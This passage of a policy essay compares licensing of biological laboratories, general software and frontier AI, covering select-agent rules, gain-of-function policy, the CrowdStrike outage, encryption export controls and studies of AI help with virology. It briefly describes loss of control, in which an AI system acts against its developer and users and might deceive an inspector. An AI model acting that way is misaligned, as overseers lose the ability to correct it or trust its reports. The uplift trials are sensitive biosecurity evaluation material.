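The levels come from a manual by the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH). The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes the manual as advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document", but acknowledges that some people use it as one. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told a Senate committee that biosafety in publicly funded American research rests primarily on this manual and one other guidance document,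 the NIH Guidelines on genetic engineering. Both rely heavily on expert judgement.

The guidance is binding mainly because funding depends on it. An institution that accepts NIH funding for genetic engineering must apply the NIH Guidelines to all such work, including projects NIH does not fund. It must also set up a biosafety committee, with at least two members from outside the institution, to review experiments and their containment. If the institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or withdraw its funding.

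Institutions also write the manual into their own policies, so a researcher who ignores it may lose access to the laboratory or even their job. General workplace safety law applies too, and a few cities have added their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has regulated genetic engineering by ordinance since 1977 and requires permits from both companies and universities.

Conditions attached to government funding work best for BSL-4 laboratories, the highest containment level, because few organisations can afford one without government help. The American BSL-4 laboratories that the Senate HELP Committee counted as active in 2018 all belonged to the government or to academic institutions with federal support. Companies can much more easily build BSL-2 and BSL-3 laboratories with their own money.

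The NIH Guidelines also have a gap, since they cover genetically modified organisms but not natural ones. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all research on biohazards, including unmodified organisms that cause disease. It would apply to every such project at an institution that receives any NIH funding. But it would still be a condition of funding, so it would not bind a company that takes no NIH money.

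### The Federal Select Agent Program

In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The following year Congress passed two statutes that require yearly reports on thefts, losses and releases of dangerous agents, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021). CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the program together. It covers about 60 organisms and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium but not the tuberculosis bacterium.

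This part of the regime is legally binding regardless of who funds the work. An organisation must register before possessing a listed agent and state which agents it will hold, where, and who will have access. Registration lasts up to three years. Anyone who knowingly possesses a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years.

The FBI checks everyone who will have access to regulated agents, and the law excludes people with serious criminal convictions, among others. The anthrax letters showed the limits of such checks. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory, though he died before any trial. Organisations that hold the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, must now also keep assessing whether their staff are suitable.

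A laboratory needs government approval for each transfer of a listed agent, and the recipient must normally be registered too. A few experiments need separate permission, such as making an agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. If an agent is stolen, lost or released, the laboratory must notify the government immediately and send a written report within seven days. A "release" includes cases where a worker is exposed or an agent escapes from a cabinet into the room, so most releases stay inside the building.

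In its annual report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program gives these figures:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| People with active security clearance | 8,902 |
| People denied access | 18 |
| Reports of releases | 273 |
| Releases that caused illness, death or spread outside a laboratory | 0 |
| Reports of losses | 9 |
| Thefts | 0 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

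Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping errors, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth. In 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, on average 19 business days after the inspection. Inspectors therefore visit often, but they do not work at the site full time as the NRC's resident inspectors do. The program also has no numerical safety goal like the NRC's, so a laboratory does not have to show that an escape would be rarer than a set rate.

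The select agent list is a weakness. Since 2003, federal authorities have learned of at least 100 cases in which select agents were found in places not registered to hold them. A proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) included a duty to report such discoveries. The list also tends to lag behind the emergence of new natural and engineered organisms, because officials have to know about an organism before they can add it.

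### Licensing in Canada and Britain

Canada comes closer to the nuclear model. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, which came fully into force in December 2015, an organisation needs a federal licence to grow, store or otherwise work with almost any organism that causes human disease, including common ones such as *Salmonella*. Organisms in their natural setting are exempt, so a clinic can take a blood sample without a licence. The licence sets out what the organisation may do and where. The organisation must appoint a biological safety officer, meet a national standard for its facilities, admit inspectors and report accidental exposures. These rules apply to universities and companies alike, whether or not they have ever had a government grant.

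Britain also relies on law. An employer must notify the Health and Safety Executive before starting most genetic engineering and must wait for its consent if the work is high-risk. Work with certain animal diseases needs a licence. Barclay argues in *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research* that Britain's "cautious yet open approach" could be a model for other countries.

Licensed laboratories can still leak. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease infected cattle near Pirbright in southern England, most probably because live virus had leaked from old drains at a licensed site shared by a government institute and a private vaccine maker. The ministry that licensed the work was also an important customer of the institute, a conflict of interest similar to the one that led the US Congress to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission. The government later moved inspections to the Health and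 Safety Executive.

### Research that could make pathogens more dangerous

Biosafety levels specify how a laboratory should do an experiment, while separate American policies cover whether the government should fund it. Most of the argument over funding is about *gain-of-function research*, which changes an organism so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. Scientists use this research to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, but the altered organism might escape, or somebody might copy the work to do harm.

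The controversy became prominent in 2011, when two teams announced they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014, the CDC found that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and Food and Drug Administration staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room at their laboratory on the NIH campus. That October, the government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible.

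A 2017 policy replaced the pause with case-by-case review by a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, says critics complained that the panel saw only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The panel never reviewed NIH-funded work on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan, which NIH officials said did not meet the policy's definition. The panel could review only what the funding agency sent it, so an agency that read the definition narrowly could keep a project from review.

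The next policy, published in 2024, gave researchers and their institutions the first responsibility for identifying risky work. Researchers had to assess their own projects and, for risky ones, write a plan to reduce the risk that NIH had to approve. Projects in the most dangerous category also needed approval from a departmental committee, according to COGR, an association of research institutions. The policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a replacement within 120 days and suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research". About 40 projects stopped, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

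The replacement took more than 14 months. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A project falls under the ban if it meets two conditions:

- It aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an organism spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts.
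- It could seriously harm society, for instance by filling hospitals beyond their capacity.

Many projects will be hard to classify, so the policy creates an independent review body for work that might lead to one of the seven outcomes. The researcher must declare the risk, and a committee at the institution helps analyse it and plan safeguards. The review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days, on whether the ban applies. Each year it may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers reported no such risk. A researcher whose work unexpectedly seems to fall under the ban must stop and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

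The audits improve on the 2017 system because reviewers can now look for projects that nobody referred to them. The main objection is to the new definition, which covers any biological agent and depends on what experts think is reasonably likely to happen, whereas the 2024 policy relied partly on a list of organisms. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told 虎嗅网's source that the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology fears the loss of research needed against future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The tuberculosis projects support the worry that the policy could be too strict, since tuberculosis usually spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

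The ban covers a proposal to make a newly designed organism in a laboratory. Purely computational research, such as software that designs the organism, is exempt unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern.

NIH's July 2026 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, keeps already flagged projects paused until the review body exists and agencies have published detailed guidance. The policy set deadlines of 18 October and 17 November 2026 for these steps. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

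### Accidents and under-reporting

Nobody knows how often laboratory workers catch infections at work. The International Society for Infectious Diseases' *Guide to Infection Control* (2019) notes that the published figures all come from surveys. One set of surveys found more than 4,000 laboratory infections between 1949 and 1974, about 4 percent of them fatal. In a survey of clinical laboratories covering 2002 to 2004, about a third reported at least one infection. Surveys miss infections that laboratories choose not to report and those whose source the worker never learned. They also rarely record how many people were doing the work, so they cannot give a rate per worker or per experiment.

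LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level* cites a Health Canada count of just over 5,000 recorded infections and 190 deaths worldwide up to 1999. Surprisingly, this is only slightly more than the earlier surveys had found by 1974. Laboratories may have become much safer after that, or fewer people may have been tracking infections.

The Select Agent Program has better data because reporting is compulsory. The 273 releases reported to it in 2024 caused no known illness, which suggests that most incidents are minor and that the layers of containment usually work. But one year of data is weak evidence about rare events. If one release in 90 caused an illness, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none among 273. The figures are even weaker evidence about an escape that starts an epidemic, which might happen once in many thousands of incidents and do more harm than all the others combined.

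A few accidents have infected people outside the laboratory. In 1978, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a university laboratory, probably through the ventilation. In 2004, researchers in Beijing caught SARS at work and infected others, one of whom died. In 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, released *Brucella* bacteria in its exhaust after using expired disinfectant, and more than 10,000 people later tested positive. These cases were discovered partly because the diseases were unusual or many people fell ill. A leak of an ordinary flu strain would be much harder to trace.

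Laboratories sometimes hide incidents even when the law requires a report. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a select agent, and the university did not tell CDC. The case came to light the next year only because a campaigner outside the government made a public records request. CDC then suspended the university's select agent research, and the university paid a $1 million penalty.

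Accident reports are also harder for the public to get from laboratories than from nuclear plants, whose reports the NRC publishes. NIH (2026) says that the public can obtain incident reports under its current Guidelines through Freedom of Information Act requests, which often involve a wait. Its draft policy would require reports of every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including potential exposures.

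### Work without federal money

A company that takes no federal money and handles no select agents falls outside almost all of these federal rules. It need not follow the CDC manual, set up a biosafety committee or report an escape to NIH. The 2026 policy on dangerous research only "strongly encourages" such institutions to adopt similar oversight, though refusing may count against them if they later seek federal funds. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must also report its privately funded gain-of-function work each year. According to the policy, stopping such research everywhere would require a new statute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that officials may also not know that privately funded work exists.

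In December 2022 a city code officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly vacant warehouse. The warehouse held an unlicensed private laboratory with about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of diseases including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The company running it made medical test kits. Federal prosecutors charged the laboratory's operator over the sale of the kits and false statements to investigators, but not over how the company kept the pathogens.

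American regulation of biological laboratories is weaker than people often assume when they cite such laboratories as a model for AI. The Select Agent Program, which Anderljung and colleagues named as a precedent, is a fair example of prior approval backed by criminal law, but it covers only 230 organisations and a short list of agents. For other work, the United States has graded containment standards that bind a laboratory mainly if it wants a grant. Grant conditions give the government little leverage over most frontier AI developers, because they are rich private companies. Canada's licensing law would be a better precedent for regulating them.

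Some proposals would close the gap. Kuiken (2024), in *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, lists a single overarching federal law among the options for Congress, along with waiting to see how the 2024 policy worked. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* calls for one agency to take over the scattered responsibilities but concedes that creating it would be politically difficult.

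*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives a reason to expect the gap to grow. AI is helping more people do advanced biology, including hobbyists and staff at poorly funded laboratories who mean no harm but have little safety training. GovAI wants a central registry of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology, and containment standards for automated laboratories, including conditions under which experiments must stop for review. It also proposes that people show a biosafety certificate or similar assurance before they can use AI models with high-risk biological capabilities. This requirement could cover private laboratories that are not bound by the conditions of federal grants, but someone would have to issue the certificates, and no federal agency now certifies the general biosafety of a private laboratory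 that takes no federal money and holds no select agents.

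## How general-purpose software is regulated

Nearly all software companies legally operate without a licence. In most countries, a student can write an operating system and release it to the public without telling any authority. Linus Torvalds did this in 1991 as a 21-year-old student in Helsinki, and Linux now runs on all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Microsoft needs no permission to sell Excel, although banks and governments rely on it. The law mostly deals with software after something has gone wrong, and even then it often protects the maker.

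### Licence terms and the limits of lawsuits

Software companies usually license a program to the customer instead of selling it, and the licence limits what they owe if the program fails. Under Microsoft's standard Windows terms, a customer can recover only direct damages, up to the price of the software. The MIT licence, which many authors of free software use, offers the program "as is", without any warranty.

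American courts usually enforce software licence terms that limit the maker's liability to other businesses. In 1993 the construction company M. A. Mortenson used a Timberline Software program to prepare a bid for work on a hospital, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court held that the licence limited Mortenson's claim to what it had paid for the program.

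People who never agreed to a licence face another obstacle, the *economic loss rule*. If a product injures nobody and damages no other property, courts generally do not let people sue in negligence for the money they lost. This is because one mistake can cause losses for an almost endless chain of people. When a faulty program closes an airport, for example, airlines, taxi drivers and travellers who miss a day's work all lose money. Since software failures mostly cause lost time and money, the rule blocks many claims.

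Victims have a better chance of compensation when software injures someone, but American courts disagree about whether software counts as a "product". The maker of a product can be liable for defects even if it wasn't careless. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed in a case about the death of a 14-year-old user. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed that Congress stop software makers from disclaiming all liability by contract, but Congress passed no such law.

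Consumer-protection agencies and prosecutors can also act after harm has occurred. In March 2017 the volunteers who maintain Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites, released a fix for a serious flaw. The credit bureau Equifax did not install it everywhere, and from May attackers used the flaw to steal the personal data of about 147 million people. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the Federal Trade Commission and other authorities. The authorities pursued Equifax for using the software carelessly, not the volunteers who wrote it. Prosecutors can charge the attackers under computer-crime law if the police catch them. Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program disabled thousands of computers in 1988, was the first person a jury convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He received probation and a fine.

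### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its customers a small file with new patterns for Falcon to look for. The file made Falcon check the 21st value in a list that had only 20. Falcon read past the end of the list and crashed, and Windows crashed with it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many could not restart normally, so technicians had to delete the file from each one by hand.

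After CrowdStrike released a faulty software update, hospitals postponed operations and some emergency call centres lost their systems. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of the losses. No regulator had to approve the update, and no general law prescribed how CrowdStrike should test it.

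Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. According to Gizmodo, Delta estimates its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million saved on fuel. ASIS International reported that Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia on claims including breach of contract, gross negligence and deceptive business practices. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions, which would be less than 2 percent of Delta's net loss. They also invoked the economic loss rule. Delta had good reason to plead gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness, because courts often refuse to let a contract excuse it.

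In May 2025 a state judge let Delta try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The judge cited Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. Delta may also pursue a computer trespass claim. But the judge dismissed the product liability and deceptive-practice claims, and the ruling suggests that the contract will cap any damages, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta recovered slowly because its computer systems were outdated and it refused their help.

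Two other groups of plaintiffs lost without a court deciding whether CrowdStrike had been careless. A federal court in Texas dismissed a class action by airline passengers because a 1978 law that deregulated the airlines overrides state-law claims related to airline services, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. Shareholders accused the company of misleading them about its testing, but a judge dismissed their suit because they had not shown any intent to defraud, according to SecurityWeek's *Investor Lawsuit Over CrowdStrike Outage Dismissed*. United Airlines may have recovered its losses without a judgment. Its cyber insurer, which is disputing United's claim, says third parties have already compensated the airline in full, Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports.

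CrowdStrike still had reasons to become more careful. Its share price fell by about a third in twelve days, though it had recovered by early 2025. Within a week of the outage, before any court had ruled, the company promised to release files like the one that caused the outage in stages and to give customers more control over when they receive them. Pressure from customers and investors probably influenced the company more than fear of damages did.

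### When software needs approval

Some software needs government approval before it can be sold, nearly always because of what it is for. In American law, a program is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. A company that sells a program for calculating insulin doses generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), even if the arithmetic is no harder than in a hospital's budget spreadsheet, which needs no clearance. The FDA asks for more evidence when a device is riskier. It exempts most low-risk devices from review, while the maker of a new pacemaker normally has to submit clinical data.

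The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, shows why regulators look at how software is used as well as at its code. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and at least three of them died. Engineers later found one of its software flaws in an older model, the Therac-20, which had injured nobody in this way. The Therac-20 had independent hardware that blocked the beam if the settings were wrong, but the designers of the Therac-25 left this out and relied on the software. Examining the code alone could not have shown whether the flaw was life-threatening.

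Aviation works similarly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft or an engine, along with the software in it, and does not license software for general use. Engineers normally follow an industry standard, DO-178C, which sorts software into five levels according to what would happen if it failed. The developer has to meet 71 objectives for planning, testing and documentation if a failure could bring the aircraft down, and none if a failure would have no effect on safety. The operating system VxWorks, for example, runs in airliners and in office printers. Boeing needs the FAA to accept it as part of an aircraft, but a printer company can install it without FAA approval.

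Approval does not guarantee safety. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had approved the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the review to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing had underestimated the danger of a failure in this software. Prior approval did let the authorities quickly ground the whole fleet, which stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

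Approval can also delay improvements to software, which changes much more often than a pacemaker or a wing. The FDA now lets medical device manufacturers submit a plan for future changes, including retraining an AI model, along with the tests each change must pass. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

This regulation depends on the maker stating a purpose. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot does not usually market it as a medical device, even though many people ask it about their symptoms. A sector regulator can regulate a hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on the model, but it has no obvious authority over the model itself.

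### When the United States controlled code

The main exception is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Americans could use and sell it freely at home, but they needed a State Department licence to export it, whether the buyer was a bank or an army. The government controlled exports because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

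In practice, software companies could easily get permission only for weak encryption, typically with keys 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 computers to break a message that the export version of the Netscape browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took eight days. Trying keys at the same speed, Doligez would have needed 2⁸⁸ times as long to break the 128-bit encryption in the American version:

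8 days × 2⁸⁸ ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ years.

Foreign customers therefore got a much less secure product, and they knew it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department said he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the First Amendment protects code as speech. In 1996, a federal judge agreed that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. The judge later struck down the licensing rules as an unconstitutional restraint on publication because they let officials refuse permission without firm deadlines or adequate court review.

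An appeals court upheld this ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another and that officials had too much discretion to stop them, but it did not hold that all software is expressive. The court then agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the 1999 decision never became a binding precedent. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that the government may still regulate it if its reasons are good enough.

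Export controls on encryption became hard to defend in practice during the 1990s. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book that contained encryption code, but not a disk with the same code on it. Volunteers legally exported the source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, as printed books and scanned the pages in Europe. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so the rules were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from foreigners. Shops and banks also needed strong encryption to do business online. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over most of the controls, allowed exports of mass-market encryption of any strength after a single technical review. Anyone could publish encryption source code online after notifying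 the government.

The weak encryption outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed them.

Bernstein's case may not help advocates of open-weight AI much, though they often cite it. An AI model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn an idea, so a court could decide that they are less like speech than Snuffle's source code was. In addition, the encryption controls failed partly because a competent programmer anywhere could write the software from published mathematics, but nobody can yet build a frontier AI model that cheaply.

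### Europe's stricter baseline

The European Union is now making the ordinary rules for software stricter with two laws, which are separate from its AI Act.

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of "products with digital elements", which include baby monitors, smartwatches, apps and computer programs (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). From December 2027, makers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws and must supply security updates, usually for at least five years. Most makers may check their own compliance. Makers of operating systems, browsers and password managers will need an outside assessment unless they follow recognised European standards, and makers of firewalls will need one even if they follow those standards. These outside assessments introduce a limited form of prior approval for general-purpose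 software, covering only security. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The duty to report came earlier, on 11 September 2026. It applies when a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the maker must send

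- an early warning within 24 hours,
- a full notification within 72 hours,
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident.

A flaw legally counts as exploited only if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission (quoted in Brombach, *CRA Reporting*, 2026). The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A faulty update like CrowdStrike's might count as a severe incident even without an attacker, since ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists loss of availability among the possible effects.

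ENISA opened its reporting website on the day the reporting duty began (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The first version works only in English, requires companies to type each report into a web form, and won't accept voluntary reports of near misses until a later phase. For organisations that look after open-source software, the duty begins on 11 December 2027.

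The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation and defines software, including AI, as a product. American courts are still divided on whether software is a product. If a defective program injures someone, the maker must pay even if it was careful, and the law firm Reed Smith notes that the maker cannot avoid this liability by contract. Victims can also claim for psychological harm and for lost or corrupted data. The maker remains responsible after the sale for as long as it controls the product, so a product may count as defective if the maker fails to supply a security update.

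The directive also makes cases easier to prove. As the law firm Covington (2025) explains, a court may order the maker to disclose evidence. If the technology is still too complex for the victim to prove the case, the court may presume that the product was defective or caused the harm, as long as this is likely. This would especially help victims of opaque AI models. But countries may keep a defence for makers whose product had a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany and the Netherlands are among those keeping it, while Finland's draft law leaves it out. Whether a country keeps this defence could decide many AI cases, since developers often cannot predict what their models will do.

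The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and the EU has not postponed that date. CMS, another law firm, notes that older products in Germany stay under the old law. However, a directive takes effect through national laws, and some of these are late. Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs by August, according to Covington, and Germany published its law on 27 October. Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by an Austrian app developer. Austrian victims may therefore have to rely on the old law for a while.

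Even if the directive had applied at the time of the CrowdStrike outage, Delta could not have claimed under it, because only natural persons can claim and purely financial loss is not enough. The second limit would also rule out a claim by a passenger whom the outage left with a hotel bill. Januschewsky also thinks that a company does not become liable as a manufacturer merely by using software internally. On that reading, the directive would not cover AI models that a developer runs only for its own internal use.

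### The case for regulating software this way

The best argument for light regulation is the amount of useful software people have written under it. Torvalds could not have paid a thousandth of what an application for a nuclear licence costs. New companies can challenge established ones with little more than a few programmers and some rented computers. There is also too much software for any agency to examine closely. Apple, which reviews every app before it appears in its store, handled about 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejected about a quarter of them. It can review that many because its checks are quick and shallow, unlike the NRC's review of a reactor.

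Sector regulators also tend to know more about the dangers of software in their field than a general software agency would. The FDA employs doctors who understand what a wrong dose does to a patient, and the FAA employs test pilots. A regulator of all software would need doctors, test pilots, and experts on bank payments and power grids.

Another advantage is that software can be repaired quickly. An airline may need months to replace a faulty part across its fleet, but a software company can send a fix to every customer within hours. If a regulator had to approve each security fix first, attackers would have more time to use the flaw. The benefit is smaller when customers install fixes themselves, because they may delay. Equifax had a fix available for two months before the theft began.

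The same speed let the faulty file in the CrowdStrike outage reach millions of computers before anyone could stop it. If CrowdStrike had taken the obvious precaution of first sending the file to a random 1 percent of its customers' computers and waiting an hour, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

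## Whether the possible harm is too great for after-the-fact remedies

The CrowdStrike outage cost America's largest companies about $5.4 billion, and a pandemic can cost thousands of times as much. The argument for licensing frontier AI starts from the premises that AI could help cause harm on the scale of a pandemic (premise 1) and that lawsuits and fines could neither deter such harm nor repair it (premise 2).

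AI could contribute to a catastrophe in three ways:

- In an *accident*, a system fails although everyone involved means well, as when software that balances a power grid makes a mistake.
- In *misuse*, someone deliberately uses a system to do harm, for instance to develop a weapon.
- In *loss of control*, a system does something that neither its developer nor its user wants, and they cannot readily stop it.

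Reactor rules mainly address accidents. American nuclear plants must have armed guards, but most of the licensing process concerns pumps, pipes and operators' mistakes. Biosafety levels also mainly address accidents, while the Select Agent Program's background checks address misuse. A virus can escape from a laboratory, but neither regime has had to deal with loss of control in this sense, where the hazard itself might deceive an inspector. Most of the recent evidence about frontier AI concerns misuse, and some concerns loss of control. If that evidence is right, the danger is serious, but it differs from the accidents that reactor licensing was developed to prevent.

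### Help with biological weapons

Researchers have studied biological risks most closely, because a small group that made a contagious virus might kill millions of people. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The report found that several companies had added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It recommends no particular policy, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

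A company may fail to rule out a danger because its tests are poor, so trials that compare people with and without AI are more informative. AI appears to help a lot with work done on a computer. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, beat 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices had up to 13 hours to solve biology problems, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

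*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices with hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, with no teacher, the participants attempted tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy.

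Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

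This is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn most novices into virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A pilot study of untrained staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), was far smaller.

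The models have also improved since then. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. One task required people to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them in the laboratory. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them (41 percent) finished the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle when only 12 finished.

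Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The 29 may have been the most capable participants, so better advice might not bring everyone up to 41 percent. Still, a repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if such a repeat found a fivefold improvement. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak safeguard in any case, since the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

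Trained biologists may be a bigger worry than novices. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model, with biologists who had PhDs but no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would have ruined it. People who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, against 6.6 for people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Every plan had at least one. In another trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and graders judged no plan both likely to succeed and highly dependent on the model's help. Anthropic also found that real experts could construct largely feasible scenarios. The model would mainly save such people time.

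Anthropic's later assessments are less reassuring. In June 2026 it decided to treat Mythos 5 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. It also thought the model could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced groups. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a planning exercise that used Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for another recent model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

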